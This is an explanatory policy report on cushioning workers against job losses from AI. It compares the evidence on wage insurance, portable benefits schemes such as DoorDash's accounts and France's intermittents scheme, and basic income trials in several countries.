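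Germany ran a scheme for displaced workers aged 50 or over that covered half the gap between their old and new wages in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. Gesine Stephan and colleagues studied it by sending information about it to some people who might qualify. This made more people aware of the scheme, but few additional people claimed, so the estimates of its effect on employment varied widely. Other German studies found minimal effects. The German evidence is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, whereas the Canadian experiment was large enough to show a small one.

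### Whether strict entry rules explain the difference

Hyman and colleagues suggest that the foreign schemes did little because their rules kept people out. Canada's 26-week deadline excluded anyone who took longer to find work, and Germans had to apply before they started a new job. In the permanent American scheme, which had neither rule, over 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks.

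Good evidence supports this explanation. In Canada, six in ten people who received the offer did not find a job in time. Few people used the American pilot, which also had a 26-week deadline. Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave people a year to find full-time work. Its effects were much like those of the American scheme, and it also paid for itself, though it served people leaving welfare rather than displaced workers.

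But take-up was also low in the United States. About half of the eligible workers used any part of the trade programme, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance. By these figures, at most about one eligible worker in eight received payments, compared with one in five in Canada. The American study concentrated on workplaces where the researchers expected more claims, so the share was probably higher at those workplaces.

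If one in eight had claimed and nobody else had changed their behaviour, each claimant would have had to earn about $146,000 more over four years, which is more than three years of their old pay. People who never claimed must therefore account for much of the effect. Hyman and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about the scheme may search harder and then find a job that pays too much to qualify. According to a survey, about 53 per cent of eligible workers had heard of the scheme. If all of them changed their behaviour, the gain would be about $34,000 each, which is still large.

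Part of the American effect may come from younger workers staying in training. They could keep their unemployment benefits for up to three years if they trained, so some were still doing so when their older colleagues were back at work. The Canadians without the offer had only ordinary unemployment benefits.

Hyman and colleagues doubt that this matters much. Their model includes no training, and when they cut its unemployment benefits to 26 weeks, the effect of wage insurance falls by at most 6.7 per cent. But the model explains only about half of the reduction in time without work, and the chance to train could explain some of the rest. A new scheme for people without that choice might therefore produce a smaller gain than $18,260.

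### What could change in a larger scheme

The American evidence comes from workers around age 50 who lost jobs to trade, while the average displaced worker in the United States is about 40. It may still apply more widely, because the scheme covered suppliers and service firms as well as factories, and its effects did not clearly differ by sex, race, education or local unemployment. Hyman and colleagues think younger people might be more willing to use such payments to enter a new industry, because they have more years to benefit from what they learn there.

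Voyer warns, however, that an earnings supplement has little chance of success where even low-paid jobs are scarce. If AI reduces hiring in many kinds of office at once, wage insurance can only speed up the search for the jobs that remain.

In that case, subsidised workers may also take jobs that others would have had. If ten people apply for one job, and it goes to a displaced manager who applied only because of wage insurance, total employment has not risen. The American study could not detect this, because fewer than 0.3 per cent of new claimants for unemployment benefits were eligible for wage insurance. On its figures, a larger scheme would still pay for itself unless more than about seven in ten of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers. This assumes that each person who misses out costs the government as much as it gains from each extra hire.

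Wage insurance could make it harder for some workers already hurt by AI to find jobs. In group discussions during the Canadian experiment, participants said the offer had led them to consider entry-level jobs in their own or other fields, though it had not made them search harder. If wage insurance has the same effect on displaced American office workers, they will compete for such jobs with the 22- to 25-year-olds whom firms are already hiring less often in occupations exposed to AI.

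Employers might also lower their offers. If a firm cuts its offer to the worker in the first example from $42,000 to $40,000, wage insurance covers half of the difference. The firm saves $2,000 a year, but she loses only $1,000 a year while the payments last. In the American scheme, employers generally did not know who was eligible, because workers sent their pay stubs to a state agency, which paid them directly. If a national scheme covered all displaced workers, employers could easily guess from a CV who was eligible.

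Employers could lower their wage offers further if more applicants had wage insurance, because a firm that lowers its offer would lose applicants without it. The firm would also risk losing its new recruits when their insurance payments end. The small American scheme provides no evidence on how much employers would lower their offers given these risks.

Some payments will go to people who would have taken the same job anyway, which is wasteful if the aim is to get people back to work but appropriate if the aim is to share a loss. Voyer concludes that the Canadian supplement worked poorly as a way to get people back to work but fairly well as insurance, since it cushioned recipients' losses. A scheme meant purely as insurance should probably last longer than two years, although longer payments would cost more and might keep people in poorly paid jobs.

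### The end of the American scheme and new proposals

Trade Adjustment Assistance ran from 1962 to 2022, so people who lose their jobs to AI today cannot use its wage insurance. They would have had trouble qualifying even before it ended. Government investigators had to decide whether trade had caused each group of layoffs, which was hard when a firm was automating at the same time. The investigators approved about 61 per cent of applications.

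In January 2016 President Barack Obama proposed wage insurance for displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. It would have covered half of lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years, for those who had spent at least three years with their old employer and earned less than $50,000 in their new job. Congress did not adopt it. Wandner reports that some broader proposals from 2007 would have cost between $3 billion and $20 billion a year, while the pilot then paid out about $15 million.

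The economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance since 1986, when he and Robert Lawrence proposed "earnings insurance" for workers hurt by trade. Brookings (2016) summarises a later version, in which payments based on the size of a worker's loss would supplement unemployment insurance and encourage people to stay in the labour force. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026), Litan considers how to protect workers from disruption caused by AI.

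Third Way, a think tank in Washington, proposes wage insurance specifically for AI in *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026). The federal government would make temporary payments to people "over a certain age" who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. The plan doesn't specify the age, the share of lost pay the payments would replace, or the cap on payments. The money would come from taxing investment income more like wages, which Horwitz and Moller estimate would raise about $40 billion a year, and from taxing gains on inherited assets, which could raise more than $200 billion over a decade. These taxes would also have to pay for training and better unemployment insurance.

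Horwitz and Moller give the example of a 56-year-old displaced by automation, for whom retraining may not restore the lost income. A minimum age directs money to people like her and keeps costs down. But in the payroll records, the clearest loss of work is among people in their early twenties, whom a minimum age would exclude. Tying payments to AI would also again require proof of why a job disappeared. Obama's test, based on years of service, was much easier to apply.

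### Who cannot claim

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who do not find another job. In the American study, about a fifth of workers just under 50 had not found another job within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance did not clearly change that share. *Resilient by Design* therefore outlines two kinds of support. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If it causes widespread and lasting joblessness, the priority would shift to an income guarantee.

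Wage insurance can't cover people who have never had a steady job, because they have no old wage to compare with the new one. For example, a graduate who hoped to earn $55,000 a year in an office but takes a restaurant job at $30,000 could not insure the $25,000 difference.

Freelancers usually have past earnings but no employer to confirm them. Under the American scheme, people who became self-employed after a layoff could claim, and a state agency would estimate their hourly wage from the new business. But their old pay had to come from a job at an approved workplace.

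A freelance translator whose income falls from $60,000 to $42,000 loses as much as the worker in the first example, but nobody has laid her off. Tax returns could show both figures, though only after the year has ended. They would not show whether she had lost clients or turned down work.

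## Portable benefits

A freelance translator with six clients has no employer to pay for her sick leave or pension, but each client could send a few per cent of her fees to the same account or fund. Such benefits are portable because they belong to the worker and follow her from one client to the next. The idea is older than gig work, and *Why Workers Need Real Portable Benefits*, a fact sheet from the workers' advocacy group NELP, notes that American workers already build up Social Security this way.

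### Accounts and pooled funds

A benefit can be portable without being insurance. Suppose a driver earns $30,000 a year and the platforms she works for put another 4 per cent of that into an account in her name. If she loses her work after a year, the account will hold $1,200, about two weeks' income. Saving six months' income would take twelve and a half years without withdrawals, ignoring interest.

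If 1,000 such drivers share an insurance fund instead of saving in separate accounts, the fund collects $1.2 million a year. If 50 of them lose their work that year, the fund can pay each one $24,000, nearly ten months' income, and the other 950 receive nothing.

The fund's advantage over individual accounts shrinks as more drivers need it at once. If 250 of the 1,000 drivers lose their work, each gets $4,800, but if all of them do, each gets $1,200, the same amount an individual account would have held.

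The table sorts the main schemes by what they cover and who pays.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who pays | Account or fund | Pays when work is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Car Fund, New York | Injury and death at work, some dental and eye care | Passengers | Fund | No |
| Uber's contributions, New York | Unemployment | Uber | Fund | Yes, under state rules |
| Proposition 22 stipend, California | Health insurance premiums | Platforms | Neither | No |
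| Hollywood writers' plan | Health and retirement | Studios | Fund | No |
| DoorDash pilots | Whatever the worker chooses | DoorDash | Account | Until the savings run out |
| Singapore's platform law | Injury, retirement, housing, medical costs | Platforms and workers | Fund for injury, accounts for the rest | No |
| India's social security code | Accidents, health, maternity, old age | Platforms, with possible public money | Fund | No |
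| French performing-arts scheme | Income between engagements | Employers, workers and the wider unemployment system | Fund | Yes |

Few schemes cover lost income, probably because it is so hard to verify without an employer.

According to NELP, studios fund a full set of benefits under the Hollywood plan by paying at least 11.25 per cent of a writer's pay towards a pension and 11.5 per cent towards health cover. This comes to about $9,300 on pay of $41,000, the minimum a writer must earn within four consecutive quarters to qualify. A writer who can't find enough work can therefore lose her health cover just as her income falls.

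### New York's Black Car Fund

Black cars are hired cars that passengers book through a dispatcher. In 1999 New York State set up a non-profit fund to provide their independent drivers with workers' compensation, which pays for medical care and part of lost earnings after an injury at work. All dispatch companies have to join (Insurance Journal, *New York Fund for Injured Black Car Drivers Wins Surcharge Fight*, 2024), so the fund avoids adverse selection.

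Passengers pay for the fund through a surcharge, which Uber puts at 2.5 per cent, or 75 cents on a $30 ride. By law, the dispatch company owes the money whether or not it bills the customer, according to the text in Justia's *Assessment of Fund Members; Customer Surcharges* (2017). The fund covered more than 100,000 drivers by 2022, including those who drove for Uber and Lyft. It also offers dental and eye care, but its power to provide extra health benefits expires in December 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *Securing of compensation* (2025).

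The Black Car Fund came through the pandemic without cutting benefits. Its director, Ira Goldstein, told NYN Media in *How the Black Car Fund survived COVID-19 and is expanding benefits* (2022) that revenue had dropped drastically but claims had dropped too. Drivers who make fewer trips have fewer accidents. If the fund had insured lost income instead, the same fall in trips would have cut its revenue and multiplied its claims. Such a fund would need large reserves or government backing.

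New York drivers also have some access to state unemployment insurance. Uber's *New York City Driver Benefits* (2026) states that the company contributes to it on their behalf, and that drivers may qualify when their work or income falls. Drivers in the city also earn an hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours they spend on trips or on the way to them, up to 56 hours a year. At $18.58 an hour, a driver can receive at most about $1,040 a year in sick pay. That replaces less than two weeks of income for someone earning $30,000 a year, while state unemployment insurance can pay for months.

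### California's health stipend

California's voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020 after a $220 million campaign led by Uber, Lyft and DoorDash (Bloomberg Law, *Many Gig Drivers Lack Prop. 22 Health Benefits, Survey Says*, 2021). The law keeps app drivers as contractors but requires the platforms to give them minimum earnings for time on trips, accident insurance and a health stipend.

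California's health insurance stipend for app-based drivers depends on their engaged hours, the time from accepting a request to completing it. According to Covered California's *App-Based Drivers (Prop 22) Health Insurance Stipend Quick Guide* (2024), a driver who averages at least 15 engaged hours a week over a quarter gets 41 per cent of the average premium for a basic "bronze" plan, and one who averages at least 25 gets 82 per cent. In 2024 these shares came to $245 and $490 a month. Drivers must buy their own insurance, so those with cover from another job or from Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, get nothing.

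These rules can make a driver's income less steady. A driver who logs in for 42 hours a week and is engaged for 60 per cent of them has about 25 engaged hours. If weaker demand cuts the share to 50 per cent, she has 21 engaged hours, and her trip earnings fall by a sixth while her stipend falls by half. The stipend is also not very portable, because each company counts only the hours a driver works for it. Someone who splits 24 engaged hours equally between two apps gets no stipend from either.

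Few workers have received the stipend. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, told CalMatters that 11 per cent of its California workers had become eligible since the law took effect and that 28 per cent of those had claimed it (The Markup, *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law*, 2024). That is about 3 per cent of Instacart's California workers. At DoorDash, 11 per cent of eligible workers used the stipend in late 2023.

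The hours threshold excludes most drivers. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2025), an industry coalition, reports that more than 92 per cent of California's app drivers averaged under 20 hours a week in 2023. DoorDash said that 80 per cent of its workers were insured through another source. But one full-time driver told CalMatters that every driver he knew was on Medi-Cal because they could not afford private insurance. The stipend therefore does not help some of the poorest drivers.

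Drivers who do qualify may struggle to collect. The Markup found that at least 32 of the 54 Proposition 22 claims filed with the state's labour department were unresolved. After the state's Supreme Court upheld the law in July 2024, the department said it had no power over such claims because the drivers were not employees. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law systematically but does not settle individual complaints.

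### DoorDash's savings accounts

In April 2024 DoorDash began testing accounts for its delivery workers in Pennsylvania. A worker qualified by making at least 100 deliveries and earning at least $1,000 before tips within three months. DoorDash then paid 4 per cent of pre-tip earnings into an account that the worker could keep after leaving and spend on anything.

About 4,400 people enrolled, 23 per cent of those eligible, according to *Portable Benefits for Gig-Workers*, a summary of DoorDash's data by the Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market think tank. In Philadelphia the share was 17 per cent. Workers had to open an account but did not have to contribute to it, so more than three quarters of those eligible passed up free money. Some may not have heard of the offer, and others may have found the sum too small to bother with.

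DoorDash's contributions were small, partly because they were based on pay before tips. NELP calculates from the company's figures that it paid in about $31 a month per worker, and that workers added an average of $6 of their own over the whole period. By the estimates NELP cites, delivery workers earn $8.96 an hour before tips and $18.94 with them, so 4 per cent of pre-tip pay is less than 2 per cent of their total earnings before expenses.

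Later pilots produced similar sums. Georgia's 5,500 participants built up an average of $163 over six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026). In Maryland, half of the participants received $157 or less, while the most active 1 per cent received over $700, according to BW Research's *DoorDash Maryland Portable Benefits Pilot Program* (2026).

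Workers mostly used the accounts as a cushion. When they moved money to their own bank in the Maryland pilot, they assigned 35 per cent of it to time off, 25 per cent to emergencies and only 4 per cent to health insurance. A sum of $157 is useful to someone who must stay at home for two days, but it would not cover two weeks without work.

DoorDash's evidence that the accounts also made people feel more secure is weak. Six months into the Pennsylvania pilot, 27 per cent of the workers surveyed said that their financial security had improved and 67 per cent saw no change. BW Research puts the share who felt more secure at 77 per cent in Pennsylvania's final results and 74 per cent in Maryland's. The published Maryland answers range from "a lot less" to "a lot more" secure, with no option for no change. Workers who had noticed no difference had to answer "more" or "less", which may be why 26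 per cent said that being given money had made them less secure.

DoorDash ran the Maryland survey itself and gave BW Research input on the report. All 294 respondents had chosen to join the pilot. The payment figures come from company records and are more reliable than the survey opinions. None of the pilots had a randomly chosen comparison group, so they cannot show whether the accounts increased workers' total savings.

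### American laws and bills in 2026

American companies hesitate to give contractors benefits because a court may treat them as a sign that the contractors are employees. Most of the new state laws on portable benefits address this fear. Gibson (2026), writing for a firm that helps companies manage contractors, lists nine states that had enacted such laws by July 2026: Alabama, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming. Idaho's took effect on 1 July.

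Portable benefit laws generally let a company contribute to a worker's account without weakening its case that the worker is a contractor (a "safe harbour"), but they do not require it to contribute. Alabama also provides a tax deduction. Workers there can use the accounts to buy health, life or income-replacement insurance, among other things, according to Del Bene's *Alabama Establishes Portable Benefit Accounts for Independent Contractors*. A worker who wanted insurance against a shortage of work would still struggle to find an insurer that sells it.

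In July 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act*, which would create a federal safe harbour. The bill went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, which Cassidy chairs. In a 2026 letter published by the committee, the bill's sponsors described it as still moving through the legislative process.

Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a bill in 2025 because it would have classified drivers as contractors without guaranteeing them any benefits. Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would require companies to contribute to portable benefits. Uber told Bloomberg Government that it would prefer a rule requiring the whole industry to take part, since many drivers use several apps. Such a rule would also stop rivals from undercutting a company that contributes.

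### Compulsory contributions in Singapore and India

Singapore's Platform Workers Act, in force since January 2025, created a legal category between employee and self-employed for drivers and delivery workers. Platforms must insure them against injury at work on the same terms as employees. They must also contribute to the Central Provident Fund, the national system of personal accounts for retirement, housing and medical costs. Contributions are compulsory for workers born in 1995 or later, and older workers can opt in.

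The rates rise each year until 2029, when workers aged 55 or under will pay 20 per cent of their earnings after expenses and platforms another 17 per cent, the same rates as for employees. On earnings of S$30,000, that is S$11,100 a year, more than nine times what a 4 per cent account would receive. The worker will be better off in old age but may have less to live on if her work falls off, because S$6,000 of the total comes out of her own pay and she cannot withdraw the money to get through a slow month.

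India's Code on Social Security took effect in November 2025. It requires platforms to pay 1 to 2 per cent of their annual turnover into a fund for gig workers, capped at 5 per cent of what they pay those workers. Under draft rules from December 2025, workers would need 90 days' work for one platform in the previous financial year, or 120 days across several, to qualify for benefits. The Code provides for accident, health, maternity and old-age benefits but does not specifically mention lost work.

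How much a levy raises depends heavily on what counts as turnover. Suppose a driver earns 200,000 rupees a year after the platform takes a fifth of each fare, or 50,000 rupees in total. A 2 per cent levy raises 1,000 rupees for that driver if only the platform's share counts, and 5,000 if the whole fare does. Either sum could buy a share of pooled accident cover but could not replace much lost income.

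### The French scheme for performing-arts workers

Since the 1960s, France has insured the *intermittents du spectacle*, the actors, musicians and technicians who work from one production to the next, against gaps between short jobs. They are legally employees during each engagement, however brief, and their employers report the hours and pay. The unemployment system therefore has a record of when work starts and stops that doesn't depend on the worker's own account.

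To qualify, a worker needs 507 hours in twelve months, a little under a third of a full-time year. Performers often receive a fee per show, and each fee counts as 12 hours, so 43 shows are enough. After short waiting periods, a worker who qualifies can draw benefits on days without work for the next twelve months. The worker then has to qualify again.

Under the formula introduced in 2016, a performer's daily benefit in euros is

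*D* = 31.36 × (0.36 *S* / 5,000 + 0.26 *H* / 507 + 0.70),

where *S* is pay over the qualifying period and *H* is hours worked. Pay above €13,700 and hours above 690 count for much less. Technicians have slightly different coefficients. The fixed 0.70 guarantees about €22 a day to everyone who qualifies, so the benefit replaces a larger share of income for low earners.

A musician might work 100 hours a month at €20 an hour for half the year and have no work in the other half. With *S* at €12,000 and *H* at 600, *D* is €58.70. In an idle month of 30 days, she receives about €1,760. In a working month, she loses 1.3 days of benefit for every ten hours worked, for a total of 13 days, so she gets about €1,000 in benefit on top of her €2,000 in pay. Her monthly income therefore ranges from about €1,760 to €3,000, while her pay alone ranges from zero to €2,000.

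The musician's benefits come to about €16,550 a year, before any waiting period. She and her employers contribute just over 11 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for ordinary jobs, but on €12,000 that raises only about €1,370. Contributions from the rest of the French workforce cover most of the difference.

In the early 2010s, when about 100,000 people drew these benefits each year, the national audit office put the gap between benefits and contributions at around €1 billion a year. Unédic, the body that manages French unemployment insurance, calculated that moving them to the ordinary rules would save only about €320 million, because many would still qualify for some benefits. The €320 million is a better guide to what the special rules cost, since the €1 billion gap measures the whole subsidy from other workers to the sector.

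The scheme gives workers and employers a strong reason to adjust the hours they report. A performer on €20 an hour who reaches 507 hours can draw more than €15,000 over the following year, while one who stops at 506 may get nothing. Some long-serving workers with at least 338 hours get six months to catch up. Some employers declare only the performances and rely on unemployment benefits to support people during rehearsals. Broadcasters have also kept the same technicians on successive short contracts for years, so the fund pays for idle days that an employer would normally cover.

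Generous cover also attracts more people to the work. The sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger showed that from the 1980s the number of *intermittents* grew much faster than the amount of work, which left less for each of them. Some would have entered the arts anyway, and defenders of the scheme say it supports rehearsal and writing that no employer pays for. Cuts are politically difficult. When the rules tightened in 2003, strikes forced the Avignon theatre festival to cancel its season.

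France's experience shows that a public fund can insure people paid by the engagement, but the scheme can be this generous only because its members are a small part of the workforce. If everyone worked like the musician, contributions would have to equal 138 per cent of pay. A scheme for all gig workers would need much lower benefits, members with more work, or a large subsidy. It would also need someone to report when each engagement began and ended, which platforms already record but a translator's private clients do not.

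### Who bears the contributions

A company that pays a benefit contribution may recover it from customers or workers. Lyft told CalMatters that it adds a 75-cent fee for driver benefits to each California ride. In Singapore, the ride-hailing company Grab raised its fee by 20 cents when the platform law took effect. Drivers can bear part of the cost even when the fee is openly labelled, because higher fares mean fewer trips.

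In a simple competitive market, the share that falls on drivers is roughly

*e*_D / (*e*_D + *e*_S),

where *e*_D measures how strongly passengers respond to fares and *e*_S how strongly drivers' hours respond to pay. If a 1 per cent rise in fares cuts trips by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent fall in pay cuts drivers' hours by 2 per cent, drivers bear a third of the cost, or 25 cents of a 75-cent surcharge.

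Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that workers often pay more than that. Jonathan Gruber found that when Chile cut its payroll tax in the 1980s, wages rose by about as much as the tax fell. In France, Antoine Bozio, Thomas Breda and colleagues found that workers bore the cost of contributions that clearly earned them benefits, while employers bore much more of the cost of other contributions. A personal account links contributions directly to benefits, so workers are especially likely to bear its cost through lower pay.

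Easy entry may cancel out gains for drivers on platforms. Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found that when Uber raised its fares in American cities, drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but were almost back to their old level within about two months. Earnings fell back because drivers worked more hours and each spent more time waiting. A benefit paid per trip could fade in the same way.

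Even if drivers end up paying for a fund, they gain insurance they could not buy alone, whereas paying for an account only exchanges wages for savings they could have built up themselves.

### Benefits with or without employee status

Supporters argue that nobody should need a single long-term employer to get sick pay or a pension. Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that such benefits help companies recruit and keep people. Many workers want to stay independent. In the Maryland survey, 14 per cent of participants chose employee status, 27 per cent preferred to stay contractors, and 59 per cent wanted to stay contractors with compulsory company contributions. The participants had already opted into DoorDash's scheme, so their views may not represent those of other drivers. Most of them wanted compulsory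 contributions, but the nine state laws let companies decide whether to contribute.

Critics think the accounts are a cheap way to avoid employing people. An American employer owes 7.65 per cent of an employee's pay for Social Security and Medicare, or $2,295 on $30,000, plus unemployment insurance and usually injury cover. A contractor pays both halves of the Social Security and Medicare contributions herself, so a company that contributes 4 per cent of only part of her earnings to an account still saves money. Laura Padin of NELP called the DoorDash accounts "glorified savings accounts". Timothy Driscoll, president of the bricklayers' union, told senators that the federal bill would speed up a "race to the bottom", according to Independent Women's *Portable Benefits Get Their Day in the Senate* (2025), a supporter's account of the hearing.

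The two sides compare the accounts with different alternatives. Even $31 a month is a gain for a driver who would otherwise be a contractor with no benefits, but it is a poor exchange for one who would otherwise have become an employee with unemployment insurance. Patrice Onwuka, who drafted a model bill for the Independent Women's Forum, says that the laws do not change existing tests of employee status. NELP replies that several bills stop courts from considering the contributions as evidence of that status, and that the Florida and Massachusetts versions it reviewed in 2025 also widened the definition of a contractor.

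Portable benefits may not replace everything that a lasting job provides. *Valuing Employment*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that people who work together over time build trust and cooperation that no public programme can easily substitute for. A fund can pay the translator when her clients disappear, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep sending her work through a bad year.

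## Income floors

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and the French scheme for performers all require someone to confirm what a worker earned or lost. An income floor keeps a person's income above a set level whether or not they work, so nobody has to show why their income is low.

### Kinds of floor

A universal basic income pays every adult the same amount, with no conditions. A negative income tax pays only people whose income is below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. A targeted guaranteed income pays a chosen group, such as poor parents or artists, with no conditions. Triggered payments start only when a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, passes a threshold.

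Fabre, Pallage and Zimmermann (2014), in *Universal Basic Income versus Unemployment Insurance*, note that the economist James Meade proposed a "social dividend" as early as 1935. Since then the idea has attracted people with very different politics. Milton Friedman wanted a negative income tax to replace existing social programmes with a single, simpler one, and Martin Luther King promoted a guaranteed income to reduce poverty.

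### How a floor insures

Suppose everyone receives a payment *G* and pays a flat tax at rate *t* on earnings *y*. Income is then

*G* + (1 − *t*)*y*.

If many workers each have an equal and independent chance of earning $60,000 or $30,000 a year, their earnings average $45,000, so paying each of them $12,000 requires a tax of 26.7 per cent (12,000 / 45,000). Each worker then ends up with $56,000 in a good year and $34,000 in a bad one. If nobody works less as a result, the certainty equivalent rises from about $42,430 to $43,630 with logarithmic utility, and from about $37,950 to $41,100 with a risk aversion of 3.

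The tax narrows the gap between good and bad years from $30,000 to $22,000, because it takes $16,000 in a good year and only $8,000 in a bad one. A payment of $12,000 from outside would leave the gap unchanged.

A negative income tax can produce the same incomes as a basic income while transferring less money. The government would pay 26.7 per cent of any shortfall below $45,000 and tax any excess at the same rate. In a bad year the worker would receive $4,000, instead of receiving $12,000 and paying back $8,000. But Fabre and colleagues point out that a negative income tax pays at the end of the tax year, and only to people able to file a return, while a basic income pays in advance. A driver who loses work in February may not be able to wait until the end of the tax year for the money.

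A floor of this kind avoids adverse selection because nobody can opt out. It also leaves little room for manipulation. A translator who moves an invoice from March to April gains nothing, because the payment and the tax rate are the same in both months. Moral hazard remains, because everyone keeps only 73 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

The table shows floors of different sizes for the same worker. If everyone earned less and the tax rate stayed the same, tax revenue would fall and the floor would have to shrink with it. The last column gives the fall in earnings that would cancel the gain from insurance.

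| Floor | Tax rate | Good year | Bad year | Certainty equivalent | Fall in earnings that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $42,430 | – |
| $6,000 | 13.3% | $58,000 | $32,000 | $43,080 | 1.5% |
| $12,000 | 26.7% | $56,000 | $34,000 | $43,630 | 2.8% |
| $24,000 | 53.3% | $52,000 | $38,000 | $44,450 | 4.6% |
| $36,000 | 80% | $48,000 | $42,000 | $44,900 | 5.5% |

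The first $12,000 adds about $1,200 to the certainty equivalent, the second $820 and the third $450, while the tax increasingly reduces the reward for working. The limits in the last column are too low because they leave out the value of extra free time. They also rise with risk aversion, and at a risk aversion of 3, earnings could fall by 7.7 per cent before a $12,000 floor stopped being worthwhile. Whether a floor is good insurance therefore depends largely on how much less people work when they have one.

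### Trials in the United States, Finland and Germany

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed both groups through surveys, employers' pay records and a time-logging phone app for *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Participants were aged 21 to 40. Their household income had averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

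Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Their labour market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 29 cents. Since recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, their households came out about $8,100 ahead.

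Recipients used the freed time mainly for leisure. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. A longer search could be a benefit of insurance if it led to better jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and can rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second their wellbeing was back at the control group's level.

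OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had often said that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. The funding gives little reason to doubt the results, because separate research grants, some from American government agencies, paid for the design and analysis, and the results were less favourable than a supporter of basic income would have hoped.

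Finland tested whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their benefit after finding a job. In 2017 and 2018 the government replaced the minimum unemployment benefits of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a basic income of €560 a month. This was about what they had received after tax, but they no longer had to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that people who took a job at €2,000 a month gained an average of about €1,150 after taxes and lost benefits, compared with about €690 under the previous system.

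In the first year, recipients worked an average of 1.5 days more than the control group's 49, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but a reform of ordinary unemployment benefits took effect that January and affected the two groups differently. Long-term unemployment was common among participants and a third had only a basic education, so many may have been unable to find a job paying €2,000, however much of it they could keep. Recipients did not give up on work either. Most continued to use employment services at a high rate, although Verho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra benefits people receive while attending training and similar programmes.

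In Germany, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, while 1,580 others served as a control group. All lived alone, and none was unemployed at the start. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on the share who worked. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3 per cent of them moved to part-time jobs. The trial was too small to rule out a fall in employment of up to five percentage points, so it does not contradict the American figure of 3.9 points. The effect on hours was close to that in the American trial.

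Most American pilots of guaranteed income have been too small to show much about its effect on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid out $481 million. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 30 randomised trials that reported on it. But half of these trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average they lost track of 37 per cent of their participants. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

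The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for a guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots. The paper's evidence includes studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts. Many pilots ran while employment was recovering from the pandemic, so a rise in employment among recipients, without a comparison group, is weak evidence that the cash caused it. The large randomised trials deserve more weight, and they suggest that cash modestly reduces work.

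### Irish artists and Alaskan residents

Ireland tried an income floor for people whose work is naturally irregular. Baker (2026), in *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*, reports that the government chose 2,000 artists and arts workers at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and paid them €325 a week from August 2022 to February 2026. About 1,000 others formed a control group.

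Recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month and their income from other work fell, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million*. They seem to have used the floor to replace some of their other paid work with work in the arts. That would differ from the American response, in which most of the freed time went to leisure.

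The scheme's payments cost €105 million, or just under €72 million after extra tax revenue and other savings. RTÉ's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot generated over €100m in benefits* reports that the official analysis put the return at €1.39 for each euro of public money. Almost €80 million of the benefit is the estimated value of recipients' better psychological wellbeing. Without that estimate, the return would be a little under 30 cents per euro.

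The French scheme pays performers more when they are out of work than when they are working. Under that scheme, the musician in the earlier example, who earns €2,000 a month for half the year, has about €1,760 in an idle month and €3,000 in a working one. The Irish payment would give her about €1,410 and €3,410 before tax. It would leave the gap between idle and working months at €2,000, but it would raise her income in every month, and nobody would have to report her hours.

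A basic income for artists requires someone to decide who counts as an artist. In October 2025 the government announced a permanent scheme, which pays 2,000 people €325 a week for three years and then selects a different 2,000. Baker reports that more than 10,000 people applied and that the government had selected 1,247 by early December 2026. Another 166 had appealed after officials judged them ineligible. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) quotes rejected applicants who called the process "maddening". An income floor for one occupation therefore still requires applicants to prove they qualify, by showing what they do rather than what they have lost.

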